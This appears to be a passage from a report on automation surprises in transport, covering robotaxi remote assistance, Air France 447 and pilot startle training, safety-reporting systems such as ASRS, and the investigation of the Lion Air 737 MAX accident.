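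MITRE (2025), an American non-profit research organisation, wants operations centres for autonomous road vehicles to have monitoring that withstands disruptions, degraded systems and attacks, and an organisation that adapts as fleets grow. A centre staffed for average demand may have too few people when the network fails.

There is little research on how to design this work. In *Design Principles for Human–Autonomy Interaction in the Maritime Domain*, Saghafian, Park and colleagues (2025) searched for empirical studies on human-centred design in highly automated shipping and found only eight publications from 2013 to 2025. They conclude that research and practice lag behind the technology. A company that wants to put one person in charge of several ships would therefore do well to measure response times in its own control room, with several ships needing attention at once, before deciding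 how many ships to assign.

### Remote help for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies use remote staff in different ways. According to the newsletter Changing Lanes, Waymo's staff advise the driving system, which evaluates the advice and stays in control of the car. Staff at the Chinese companies Baidu and WeRide can drive the cars remotely.

Neither arrangement helps much when someone must act within a second or two. In a 2026 collision that the NTSB is investigating, a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles per hour braked but hit a child, who reported minor injuries. A car at that speed covers about 15 metres in 2 seconds. After the impact, the remote assistant called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb. The automation has to handle a situation like this alone, which in Rødseth's terms puts it in the fully autonomous region.

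A remote assistant can also give the wrong answer despite having plenty of time. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it, and there was no crash.

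The car had been right to stop, and it could have stayed there until the bus left. Comparing the response deadline with the maximum response time would not have revealed a problem. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary account does not cover what the assistant could see or how quickly they answered. But the design had a weakness, because one mistaken answer could end a safe stop. Waymo could require stronger evidence for moving off than for staying stopped, for instance by having the car ask a second assistant whenever it detects a possible school bus.

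Many companies say their remote assistants play no part in safety because they only give the cars hints and do not drive them. Koopman, in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, objects that the industry is trying "to have it both ways, leaving nobody accountable". The Austin incident supports this objection, because the car moved based on the assistant's answer even though the assistant was not driving.

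Leaving a car stopped can also hold up traffic. *Autonomous Vehicle Traffic Delay Incident and Rapid Response* is a case study of two Cruise robotaxis involved in a long traffic delay in Austin in June 2023, after illegally parked cars had narrowed a street. A remote assistant who knows that a stopped car is delaying traffic may feel some pressure to get it moving.

Researchers have begun to use such events as evidence for policy. Phillips, Elvik and Nævestad (2026), in a chapter of *Safety by Design*, seek lessons about road safety in automated traffic from remotely managed incidents. The Austin incident suggests that a technical fix has limits. A month earlier, after a series of similar incidents, Waymo had announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. Better software might have recognised the bus without human help, but a car's safety also depends on the person who responds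 as long as the car can request help.

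## Can training prepare operators for surprises?

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The trouble began when the aircraft lost its airspeed readings, a fault all three pilots had practised handling in a simulator. The copilot at the controls had done the exercise four months earlier.

*Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigator, the BEA, reconstructs flight 447 from its recorders. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit at 35,000 feet. Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode called alternate law, which in this case removed the automatic protection against stalling. Eleven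 seconds later one copilot correctly said "we've lost the speeds", but neither called for the unreliable airspeed procedure.

The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, losing speed. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a stall warning began and lasted 54 seconds. The pilot applied full power and kept raising the nose, although a pilot has to lower it to get out of a stall. Neither copilot mentioned the warning. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and did not identify the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes later.

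The BEA thinks the pilot flying may have believed that the aircraft was going too fast. The airframe was shaking, and pilots were taught in their theoretical training that such shaking could mean either excessive speed or a stall. On the A330, it occurs only near a stall. He may also have shared a common belief that this aircraft could not stall, although in alternate law it could.

### What the crew had practised

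In the simulator exercise, the airspeed indicators had disagreed without any warnings. On the real flight, the crew received a rapid series of messages about the consequences of the fault, but none about its cause.

The copilots' stall training resembled the accident even less. They had experienced the stall warning only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at about 10,000 feet, when they were expecting it and had prepared their response. An aircraft cruising at high altitude is much closer to a stall. The BEA suggests that the pilot flying may have been aiming for a nose-up angle of about 12.5 degrees, which he would have remembered from the procedure for a stall warning at take-off. If so, he remembered the procedure correctly but used it in a phase of flight it was not meant for.

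Air France added a simulator session that summer covering high-altitude flight in alternate law, an approach to a stall with the warning sounding, and a landing without airspeed readings. In September 2009 Airbus recommended that airlines practise flying by hand at high altitude. The BEA later asked the European regulator to require regular stall practice, including at high altitude, and to build the effects of surprise into training scenarios.

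An airline can add a missing exercise fairly easily, but the next crew may face a different fault. Preparing pilots for something they have not rehearsed is harder. The BEA doubted that existing training did this, because the exercises were repetitive and crews knew them well.

### Familiar failures in an unfamiliar form

Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested this in an experiment published in 2013. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), an announcement of their study, refers to recent fatal crashes in which pilots did not apply skills they had learned in training. According to Rankin and colleagues, pilots in the experiment quickly recognised abnormal events and carried out the solutions when the events occurred in a training scenario, but failed to recognise similar events and recall the response in a different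 context.

A pilot who knows that today's exercise is an engine failure has to carry out the right response but not work out which one is needed. Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence that the pilot would cope with an engine failure on an ordinary flight. The experiment changed both the context and what pilots expected, so it cannot separate the two effects. In Landman's experiment, pilots were worse at recovering from a loss of control when it was unexpected, which suggests that expectation matters by itself.

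More practice in flying by hand would only partly prepare pilots for surprises. In *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit* (2014), Casner and others found that pilots who use automation keep their skills in scanning instruments and controlling the aircraft reasonably well. How well they keep the thinking skills needed for manual flying may depend on how actively they supervise the automation. The copilots of flight 447 had a different handling problem, because they had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude.

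### Practice without a script

Landman tested whether less predictable practice would help. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, a type largely unfamiliar to them. Each pilot flew 14 short practice runs, totalling about half an hour, in which either an engine or the rudder failed.

Ten pilots knew in advance what would fail and practised each failure several times before moving on to the next. For the other ten, Landman mixed the failures and varied details such as the wind, the moment of failure and the side affected. These pilots knew only that something would go wrong, and were told what had failed after the first run of each pair.

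In the main test, the right engine lost more than half its power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Uneven thrust tends to turn and roll the aircraft towards the weaker engine. Below about 80 knots, the remaining controls cannot prevent this if the good engine is at high power. The pilots therefore had to land either fast or with little power, and neither group had practised such a landing.

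| Measure | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 pilots | 2 of 10 pilots |
| Power on the good engine when speed fell to 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Share of the last stage flown with power adjusted to reduce the imbalance | 46% | 18% |
| Ease of understanding the failures (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.10 |
| Surprise (1 to 5) | 2.5 | 3.1 |

The differences in engine power and in understanding are large, at about 1.3 standard deviations each. If the training had made no difference, a gap in landings at least this wide would occur about once in 180 such experiments. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air. Three in that group responded to losing roll control by adding power, which made the problem worse.

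The pilots given varied practice took longer to identify the failures during training, which made the method look worse. An instructor who judged the two methods by how smoothly the sessions went would probably have chosen the wrong one.

Landman also gave both groups a surprise unrelated to their practice, an airspeed indicator that read lower and lower after take-off. The varied group took 118 seconds on average to identify it and the predictable group 136 seconds, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.26). With nine usable times in each group, the test could have missed a modest benefit, but it gives no good evidence that varied practice makes people better at handling surprises in general. The pilots seem to have gained a better understanding of uneven thrust, which they could apply to a new problem of the same kind.

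That is still useful, but it means trainers have to choose which principles to teach. Half an hour of practice with varied engine failures would probably not have saved flight 447. Practice with unreliable airspeed, at several altitudes and with different combinations of warnings, might have had a better chance.

### Routines for the first few seconds

Because nobody can rehearse every failure, some trainers teach a short routine to use after any startling event. The best documented is COOL, which has four steps:

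- **Calm down:** take a deep breath, sit up straight, relax the shoulders and arms, and notice how hard you are pressing on the controls.
- **Observe:** check the basic flight readings, such as speed and altitude, and say them aloud.
- **Outline:** concentrate on the problem and analyse it.
- **Lead:** make a plan and act on it.

The breathing is meant to reduce stress, and the observation to stop the pilot from settling on an explanation before looking at the evidence. On flight 447, a pilot who read out the aircraft's nose angle, altitude and rate of climb might have noticed that the nose was much too high.

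In *Testing the Applicability of a Checklist-Based Startle Management Method in the Simulator* (2019), Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues had twelve pilots practise the COOL routine and then fly four scenarios with startling events. The pilots used the full routine in 90 to 100% of cases and rated its usefulness 4 out of 5 on average, but they had difficulty prioritising immediate threats over the routine.

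A fuller article, *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots* (Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues, 2020), examined performance after the routine. It also describes twelve trained pilots in a simulated light twin-engine aircraft, quite possibly the same twelve, so the two publications should not count as independent trials. PsyPost's *A mnemonic procedure could improve decision making in pilots* (2020) reports a possible benefit for decisions but also quotes Landman on the drawbacks. Some pilots started the routine too soon and concentrated on its steps instead of more pressing problems, and some found it complex and distracting.

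Pilots' approval of a routine is weak evidence that it works. Pilots in a trial rated an earlier routine 8.3 out of 10, but their task was to perform it properly rather than to make the best decisions.

Pilots may also ignore a routine when its use is optional. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2019), in *Pilot Evaluations of a Non-Verbal Startle and Surprise Management Method*, tried a different method during an airline's regular simulator training. After a video lesson, 38 pilots flew a scenario in crews of two where they could apply the method. Only seven (18.4%) did, and many of the pilots doubted that it applied to the scenario or to their normal work. The low figure may reflect the teaching as much as the method, since a video is much less preparation than simulator practice.

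### Does the routine cost time?

Training can prepare operators for surprises, but whether a trained pause is safe depends on what the vehicle will do in the meantime. When the autopilot disconnected on flight 447, the aircraft needed gentle corrections to keep its wings level, but alternate law would have kept it nearly level in pitch without any input from the pilots. Taking a few seconds to breathe and look would have been much safer than pulling the nose up. After the stall, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, so a ten-second routine would have lost about 1,700 feet before anyone lowered the nose.

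Pilots should take any action that cannot wait before they start a routine called Reset. Halldale's *First Look*, an article on Reset in airline operations, gives this advice for upsets, in which the aircraft has departed from normal flight. It adds that Reset can still help with the decisions that follow. Several pilots found the routine too long, and they used its steps for moving back physically and relaxing the muscles less than the other steps.

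*Easy as ABC* describes a simulator experiment with 25 airline pilots on a simpler routine, "Aviate, Breathe, Check", which was devised after some pilots said that COOL added too much work. The pilot first controls the aircraft's path, then manages stress, and only then looks for the cause. This order makes better sense because it puts the urgent task first, but the first step helps only if the pilot knows how to control the aircraft, and the pilot flying on flight 447 was trying to control its path throughout.

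One deep breath is also unlikely to end the effects of a strong startle. Diarra and colleagues report that such a startle can disrupt simple movements for 3 seconds, complex ones for up to 10 seconds, and information processing for 30 to 60 seconds. A pilot who feels calm after the routine may still be thinking less clearly than usual, which is a good reason to have a colleague check the diagnosis.

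### Beyond the airline simulator

These experiments used small groups of pilots, who usually flew alone, although airline pilots work in pairs. The pilots also knew they were in a simulator and that something would probably go wrong. Landman's main test of varied practice came soon after the practice, so it cannot show whether the benefit lasts until a real emergency months or years later.

Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues, in *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* (2026), used more realistic scenarios with 22 two-pilot crews and found that crews that performed better tended to switch more often between immediate control and longer-term planning. Instructors can look for this switching, but the study did not test whether training could produce it.

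Varied practice did not originate in aviation, which gives some reason to expect it to work elsewhere. Mathematics teachers mix types of problem so that pupils have to choose a method as well as apply it, and researchers have found that mixed practice also helps people learn physical skills. A ship's officer could practise responding to a loss of steering that is sometimes caused by a failed thruster and sometimes by an autopilot left on. This practice would have required the crew of the Manawanui to check the mode before concluding that the fault was mechanical.

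The startle routines would need more adaptation. A train driver can often make the situation safer by braking, whereas a pilot cannot stop in the air. A remote operator may first have to decide which of several vehicles needs help. A breathing exercise would be dangerous for a motorist who has three seconds to brake.

Motorists are also the hardest group to train, since most have no regular simulator sessions or checks after they get a licence. Carmakers can explain the automation's limits, but some drivers in Victor and colleagues' test-track experiment crashed even after such an explanation. Practising a takeover might work better than hearing about one. The experiments on pilots cannot show how much practice drivers would need or how often they would need to repeat it.

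### Is training a substitute for better design?

A manufacturer that responds to every confusing system with more training leaves operators to make up for its poor design. Flight 447 strongly supports this objection. When the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the data the stall warning depended on, and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose could make the data valid again and restart the warning. At least twice, the pilot responded to the restarted warning by raising the nose, which silenced it. Instructors could teach pilots about this behaviour, but it would be better to redesign the warning.

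Training and procedures can also make a hazard look solved. The BEA found that the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities had believed the risk from lost airspeed readings was under control, partly because a procedure existed. Crews had repeatedly failed to apply that procedure in earlier incidents, but the reporting system had not revealed this. Boeing's safety board had made a similar assumption about the 737's altimeters.

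In May 2026 a Paris appeals court found Airbus and Air France guilty of involuntary manslaughter and held them solely culpable, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). A lower court had acquitted them in 2023, finding errors of "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the crash. The appeal verdict places the legal blame on the companies, not the crew, but it does not settle how an airline should divide its effort between equipment and training.

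Operators still need training because no design removes every surprise. Air France replaced the probes, but something other than ice could block a new one, or a different sensor could fail in a way nobody has foreseen. The crew would still have to fly the aircraft. The BEA recommended changes to the stall warning and cockpit displays as well as to training.

Designers should therefore fix the faults they know about, and airlines should train crews for what remains. Before a manufacturer or regulator counts a pilot's response as protection against a known fault, it should test crews who do not know the fault is coming. If many of them miss it, as Casner's results suggest they might, the fault needs another safeguard, even if the same crews respond well when they expect it.

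## Which surprises get reported, and who learns of them?

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport in Virginia misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountaintop. United warned its own pilots, but six weeks later the crew of TWA flight 514 misunderstood the same kind of clearance at the same place, and the aircraft hit the mountain, killing everyone on board.

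At the time, no system existed for passing such a warning to pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The FAA asked NASA to set one up, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. Automation surprises pose the same problem, because every aircraft of a type has the same confusing modes and the crew who most need to hear about one may work for another airline.

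### From the cockpit to the database

Suppose an autopilot changes mode during a descent and the aircraft loses height faster than the crew intended. The pilots notice within a few seconds and correct it. Other crews will learn of this only if the information passes through several stages.

Pilots don't always notice a mode change, so some may go unreported. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, quotes an FAA team that studied incident and accident reports in 1996. Incorrect settings played a part in 28% of the reports, and lack of mode awareness in 6%. The team had expected lack of mode awareness to appear more often, and suggested that people find it difficult to report something they were not aware of.

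Pilots must also think the event is worth reporting. *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires captains, controllers, maintenance staff, and aircraft designers and builders, among others, to report certain events within 72 hours. The EU's list of these events includes misinterpreting an automation mode, but only if this endangered the aircraft or could have done so. A crew that corrected the mistake in three seconds may reasonably decide that it posed no such danger. Most of the surprises in the Dutch pilot survey were harmless. Airlines must also run a system for reporting such events, but using it is voluntary.

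A pilot who reports mode confusion has to admit in writing that they did not understand what their aircraft was doing, possibly to someone who can suspend their licence. The American reporting system, ASRS, deals with this by having NASA collect the reports instead of the regulator, the FAA. The FAA pays for the system, but NASA does not tell it who reported what. NASA returns the part of the form with the pilot's name as a receipt and keeps no copy.

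The receipt can protect a pilot from punishment. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a pilot who broke a rule and reported it to NASA within ten days will not be fined or suspended, though the FAA may still record a violation. The rule-breaking must have been inadvertent, and the pilot must have had no other violation in the previous five years. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or cases that reveal incompetence. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities without removing the names.

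Europe relies on just culture, which the European Union defines as a culture that does not punish people for actions, omissions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. This should protect a pilot surprised by an automation mode, especially if the pilot was never taught about it. However, national criminal law can override this protection, and it does not stop victims from suing.

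Protection for people who report also depends on enforcement, and the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2020) found that 11 member states had failed to appoint the body responsible for it. In small companies, colleagues could sometimes work out from the circumstances who had been involved, even with the names removed, so a pilot at a firm with three captains might reasonably decide not to report.

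Even a frank report can lose its most useful content when someone classifies it. Classifying an event as "misinterpretation of automation mode" attributes the problem to the crew's understanding before anyone has asked whether the display was clear. The pilots might call the same event a system malfunction, as many in the Dutch survey did. A researcher who searches only one of these categories will miss the reports filed under the other.

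Finally, staff have to choose the report for analysis from thousands of others. Two ASRS analysts read each one within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, and may telephone the pilot for details. They record a broad classification of every report but fully analyse only some. Less than 20% of reports enter the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules* page for the data. Analysts have to weigh a report of a three-second surprise against reports of near-collisions. Similarly, some European authorities told the European Commission that collecting and processing reports left them little time for analysis.

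### What the reports have changed

ASRS has received more than 2.3 million reports and sent over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. NASA says the system contributed considerably to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bars crews from non-essential activities during critical phases of flight. NASA also credits ASRS with a role in the origins of the airborne collision warning system and in the decision to rename the "pilot not flying" the "pilot monitoring". The new name describes what that pilot should do while the other pilot, or the automation, flies.

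Most of the changes are much smaller. In 2023, after an alert, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern, and said it would correct them. Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather.

These examples suggest that reporting works best when somebody can fix the problem quickly. Of the 1,556 alerts that NASA lists by subject for 2014 to 2023, 389 concerned airport facilities, 295 aircraft systems and only 44 avionics, the aircraft's electronics. Some automation problems are presumably listed under aircraft systems, so the avionics figure does not include them all. An airport can repaint a sign in a few weeks, but changing an autopilot requires engineering, testing and approval, and NASA cannot order either change.

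It is also unclear how much manufacturers learn from the reports, although their designers are the people who most need to read them when a mode keeps surprising crews. In the same ten years, ASRS staff carried out 230 database searches on request, of which 58 were for the FAA, 43 for airlines and one for an aircraft manufacturer. Manufacturers can also search the public database themselves, and NASA can send them alerts, so the single request does not prove a lack of interest.

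NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the reports to its own programme prevented. In Europe, the accident rate fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights after the regulation took effect, while the number of reports grew from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019. The European Commission thinks reporting probably helped, but could not separate its effect from everything else that airlines and regulators were doing.

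### Why reports cannot show how often surprises happen

The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = surprises × share noticed × share of those reported

Suppose pilots at one airline notice 200 surprises a year and report 5% of them, while pilots at a second airline notice 100 and report 40%. The first airline receives 10 reports and the second receives 40. Because its pilots trust the reporting system, the second airline looks four times worse, even though they notice half as many surprises.

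A fall in reports is just as ambiguous. The Air Charter Safety Foundation collects reports from American charter operators, and its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) shows the monthly total falling from 210 in January to 146 in June. The foundation suggests that flying may have become safer, that winter weather and holiday traffic may have raised the earlier figures, or that fewer people may have bothered to report. ASRS reports fell by 39% in 2020, but the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, so the fall doesn't show that flying became safer.

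ASRS reports are good for finding hazards, and the FAA recommends them for this, but it advises against using them to work out trends or how common different events are. Nobody checks most of the reports, and even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence. A single report can show that a mode is confusing, but even with a thousand reports, researchers cannot tell how often it confuses people unless they also know how many flights took place and how many crews did not report problems.

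### Four kinds of transport, few common measures

Outside aviation, the records are much thinner. In their 2021 review of automated transport, Hoem and colleagues asked what the main safety and security problems were, what each kind of transport could learn from the others about sensemaking and meaningful human control, and which technical, human and organisational measures mattered most. They drew on published studies and on Norwegian projects, several of which they knew first-hand.

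| Transport | Evidence in the review | What it is measured against |
|---|---|---|
| Ships | A small test ferry ran into the harbour when its positioning system failed | Nothing |
| Drones | 50 to 100 mishaps, against 1 for aircraft with pilots on board | 100,000 flight hours |
| Driverless metros | No accidents found, on 48 lines in 32 cities | Nothing |
| Google's cars, 2009 to 2015 | 3 crashes serious enough to report to police | 2.2 million km |
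| Hospital robots | 100 to 130 minor incidents among 21 robots | One year |
| Shuttle buses | No injuries among about 40,500 passengers | Almost 22,000 km |

The robots have carried food, medicine, laundry and rubbish around St. Olav Hospital in Norway since 2006, at about walking pace or slower. The hospital kept poor records, so Johnsen, Hoem and colleagues (2019), in *Experiences of main risks and mitigation in autonomous transport systems*, estimated the incidents from interviews. They also estimated 15 emergency stops a year for the whole fleet. The 2021 review gives this as 15 for each robot, which would make 315 for the fleet. The 2019 figure must be right, because Johnsen and colleagues also report 0.36 stops per 1,000 kilometres, and the fleet covers about 42,000 kilometres a year, which gives about 15 stops.

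One of the hospital's problems shows how a good record could be useful. A robot in the basement collided with forklifts because its laser sensor scanned underneath them and detected free space. The staff hung a rubber skirt below the forklift so that the sensor could detect it. Johnsen and colleagues compare this with the crash that killed Joshua Brown in 2016, when his Tesla failed to brake for a trailer that stood high above the road. The two problems were similar, but no reporting system connected them.

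The shuttle buses ran at five Norwegian sites, at an average of 15 kilometres an hour, with an operator on board. They braked abruptly when cyclists passed close by, and snow, heavy rain, fog and roadside plants disturbed their sensors. The operators had to report incidents, and they also logged three kinds of intervention: an emergency stop by the bus, a gentler stop by the operator, and a switch to manual driving. These categories did not record whether the operator had expected the bus to stop, so nobody could use them to count surprises.

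The absence of injuries is less reassuring than it sounds. If injuries happened at random at a rate of r per kilometre, the chance of seeing none in 22,000 kilometres would be:

e^(−22,000 × r)

This is still 5% when r is about 1 in 7,300 kilometres, so the trials can't rule out a rate that would be terrible for a bus service.

The figures for Google's cars have a similar weakness. Three crashes in 2.2 million kilometres is 1.36 per million, about a third of the rate of roughly 4 for human drivers in the same area. But with so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 4 per million, so it may be no lower than the human rate. Google's engineers were also on board to take over. The comparison also depends on which human drivers are used, since Johnsen and colleagues give a rate of 3 fatal road accidents per billion vehicle-kilometres for Norway and 7.3 for America.

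Comparing different kinds of transport is harder still. Each robot runs for about 4 hours a day, and the robots' yearly distance implies about 250 working days, or 21,000 hours a year for the fleet. Their incident rate is therefore roughly 500 to 600 per 100,000 hours, several times the rate for drones. But a robot incident is usually a bump against something left in a corridor, while a drone mishap may end with the drone falling on someone. All these figures are also old, and data from Google's 2015 cars are a poor guide to robotaxis in 2026.

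The review's account of how projects approached automation has aged better. Many developers automated as much as they could, assumed that a person would supervise the rest, and thought about that person's job only late. Hoem and colleagues recommend involving human factors specialists from the start, giving systems several independent sensors, defining the operational envelope, and collecting data on failures and unforeseen events. They found that few of the new rules for automated transport required systematic reporting, and called this "a risk in itself". Norway's maritime authority, for instance, did not require it for the ferry.

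### What the rules require now

Regulators have done a lot since 2021, but mostly about crashes. That year the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, issued its Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or Level 2 assistance. It amended the Order in 2025. The Waymo car that drove past a school bus in Austin hit nothing, so the Order did not require a report.

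California goes further for cars being tested. Its long-standing rules require companies to report collisions and, once a year, how often the car or its test driver had to switch off the automation because of a failure or for safety. In 2025 the state proposed extending these rules to events such as system failures, stranded cars and hard braking. Hard braking for no visible reason surprises people, so the change would capture many more automation surprises.

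Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers require companies to share safety information. It also provides for inspectors who, much as air accident investigators do, investigate incidents to reduce future risk rather than to establish blame. The Act leaves most of the details to later regulations, and the government planned to bring the full system into force in 2027.

The IMO code for autonomous ships is still voluntary, so it cannot by itself require anyone to report a surprise. IMO's older safety management code requires shipping companies to have procedures for reporting hazardous situations, but these reports go to the company.

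| System | Must someone report an unexpected manoeuvre without a crash? | Does it record what the operator understood? | Who can see the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | No, but anyone may | Often, in the reporter's own words | Anyone, for the reports in the database, with names removed |
| EU aviation | Yes, if it endangered someone or could have | Partly, since misreading a mode is a category | Authorities, and approved parties on request; the public gets summaries |
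| US Standing General Order | No | Not as a separate question | Anyone, apart from details the company may withhold |
| California, cars on test | Only if it led someone to switch off the automation, under the long-standing rules | Not as a separate question | Anyone |
| Britain | Depends on the regulations | An inspector could ask | Depends on the regulations |
| Ships | To the company, if it was hazardous | Depends on the company | Mainly the company |

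What a report contains also depends on who writes it. In aviation, the writer is often the pilot who was surprised. Under the American road rules, it is the company, which has the vehicle's data but may never have asked the person in the driver's seat what they expected the car to do. Johnsen and colleagues argued in 2019 that investigators should record both what the system did and how the people involved understood it.

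### Should companies have to share?

Companies have some good reasons to keep reports confidential. People report more when they trust the recipient, and the European Union restricts access to its central database for this reason. A company that encourages reporting will also record more incidents, and journalists or competitors may use the total against it. Detailed accounts of failures may reveal how a company's software works and, in some cases, how to attack it.

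These reasons justify different kinds of secrecy. A pilot's fear of punishment justifies removing the pilot's name, but not hiding what the autopilot did. If a fault would help an attacker, the manufacturer should hear about it first and have time to fix it, but Johnsen and colleagues warn that lasting secrecy stops others from judging their own risks and gives them a false sense of security. The best answer to an unfair comparison of totals is to publish the distance driven as well.

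ASRS publishes reporters' accounts with the names removed. The Standing General Order's public data include the company's name, but the company may ask the regulator to withhold its account of the crash, the software version and whether the vehicle was operating within its intended conditions. Those are among the most useful parts of the report for understanding a surprise.

Removing names would work less well for robotaxis, because only a few companies run them and a description of the car or the street could identify the operator. Airlines have partly solved this problem by pooling their private safety data. NLR's *Proliferation of voluntarily-submitted safety information*, a page from the Dutch aerospace research centre, describes how more and more of them agreed to do so in a programme run jointly by government and industry. A pool lets members learn from each other without publicity,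 but it does less for outsiders, who might include a small ferry operator, a hospital with robots or a researcher who wants to check the conclusions.

Where there is no reporting system, the public record consists largely of what reaches the news, and journalists have little reason to cover a car that brakes unnecessarily and then drives on. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) uses a widely cited database of AI incidents drawn mostly from press reports. The database held 1,256 incidents from 2013 to 2025, whereas ASRS receives several times that many reports in a month.

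The case for sharing is strongest for harmless surprises, which companies can also most easily keep to themselves. A regulator could require companies to report them to an independent body like NASA, which would remove the names, hold back details of security flaws until the manufacturer had fixed them, and publish the rest. Companies would still have to trust that body, and it would need enough staff to read the reports. The report form should also ask what the operator expected the machine to do, because the vehicle's data cannot show this.

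## How can an investigation turn a surprise into a safer system?

On the evening of 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew flying from Denpasar to Jakarta regained control of a Boeing 737 MAX that kept pushing its own nose down. Early the next morning, another crew took off in the same aircraft, which still had the same fault. It crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The official account of both flights is the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigator. An engineer in Denpasar had just replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor, a vane that measures the angle at which the wing meets the air, and the new one read about 21 degrees too high. As soon as the evening flight took off, the captain's control column began to shake, which normally warns of a stall, and it kept shaking for 96 minutes. The captain compared the displays,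 worked out that his own were wrong and gave control to the first officer.

A third pilot, who was travelling in the cockpit, then noticed that the aircraft was diving. MCAS, a flight control system that the pilots' manuals did not mention, was responding to the false reading by trimming (tilting) the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. After three such movements, the captain decided he had a runaway stabilizer and cut the power to the trim motor. The problem came back when he restored the power, so he cut it again, and the crew trimmed by hand the rest of the way to Jakarta.

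Like the captain with the false airspeed warning, he had found an action that worked without finding the cause. But in the aircraft's log he wrote only that the airspeed and altitude readings had disagreed and that a warning light had come on. He left out the shaking column, the runaway stabilizer and the switches that had stopped it, which were back in their normal position after landing. He told the airline's safety department slightly more, writing that the trim system was "running to the wrong direction". The department acknowledged this report around 8:30 the next morning, about two hours after the crash.

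### From the event back to the design

Johnsen and Park recommend a sequence for investigating such events, adapted from the methods of the Norwegian and Australian accident investigators:

1. Plot what happened, with a row for each person or machine and time running across the page.
2. Work out what each person perceived, understood and expected at the important moments.
3. Examine the local conditions, such as fatigue or noise, and the barriers that should have stopped the event.
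4. Trace the weaknesses back to decisions about design, organisation and regulation.

For the Lion Air flights, the second step might produce a table like this:

| Person | Perceived | Understood | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain, evening flight | Shaking column, conflicting displays, nose trimming down by itself | Faulty instruments on his side and a runaway stabilizer | To reach Jakarta safely with the electric trim off |
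| Engineer in Jakarta | A log entry about airspeed, altitude and a warning light | A fault in the system that measures air pressure | That flushing its pipes had solved the problem |
| Airline's duty manager | The captain's short report | An everyday technical problem | No need for urgent action |
| Captain, morning flight | Shaking column, nose repeatedly going down | Unclear | Unclear |
| First officer, morning flight | Something abnormal about the controls | Apparently not that he had to keep trimming the nose up | Unclear |

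Investigators could interview survivors, but KNKT had only the recordings for the two pilots who died. These do not show why the captain never told the first officer how much he was trimming. He may not have realised it himself.

Several safeguards failed before the morning flight. The engineer in Denpasar said the new sensor had passed its installation test, but he had not recorded the readings, and the photographs he gave KNKT as evidence showed a different aircraft. When American investigators and Boeing repeated the test with a deliberately misaligned sensor, the test revealed the fault.

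Lion Air's aircraft also lacked an alert that Boeing had designed every MAX to display when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The software included the alert only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which Lion Air had not chosen. Boeing discovered the mistake after the MAX entered service, decided that it did not affect safety and left the correction for the next software update. KNKT thinks the evening crew would most likely have reported such an alert. The engineer in Jakarta would then have had a repair procedure that included checking the sensor values. The procedures for the faults in the log did not include that check.

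An investigator who stopped at the captain's incomplete log entry would probably recommend better reporting. That would be worthwhile, but one bad sensor could still set off MCAS.

### What Boeing expected pilots to do

Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled near a stall. The company wanted the MAX to feel enough like the previous 737 that pilots would not need simulator training. In the original design, MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing raised this limit to 2.5 degrees at low speeds, but it still rated an unwanted activation as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". Because of that rating, its engineers did not have to do the more rigorous analyses that could have exposed MCAS's dependence on one sensor.

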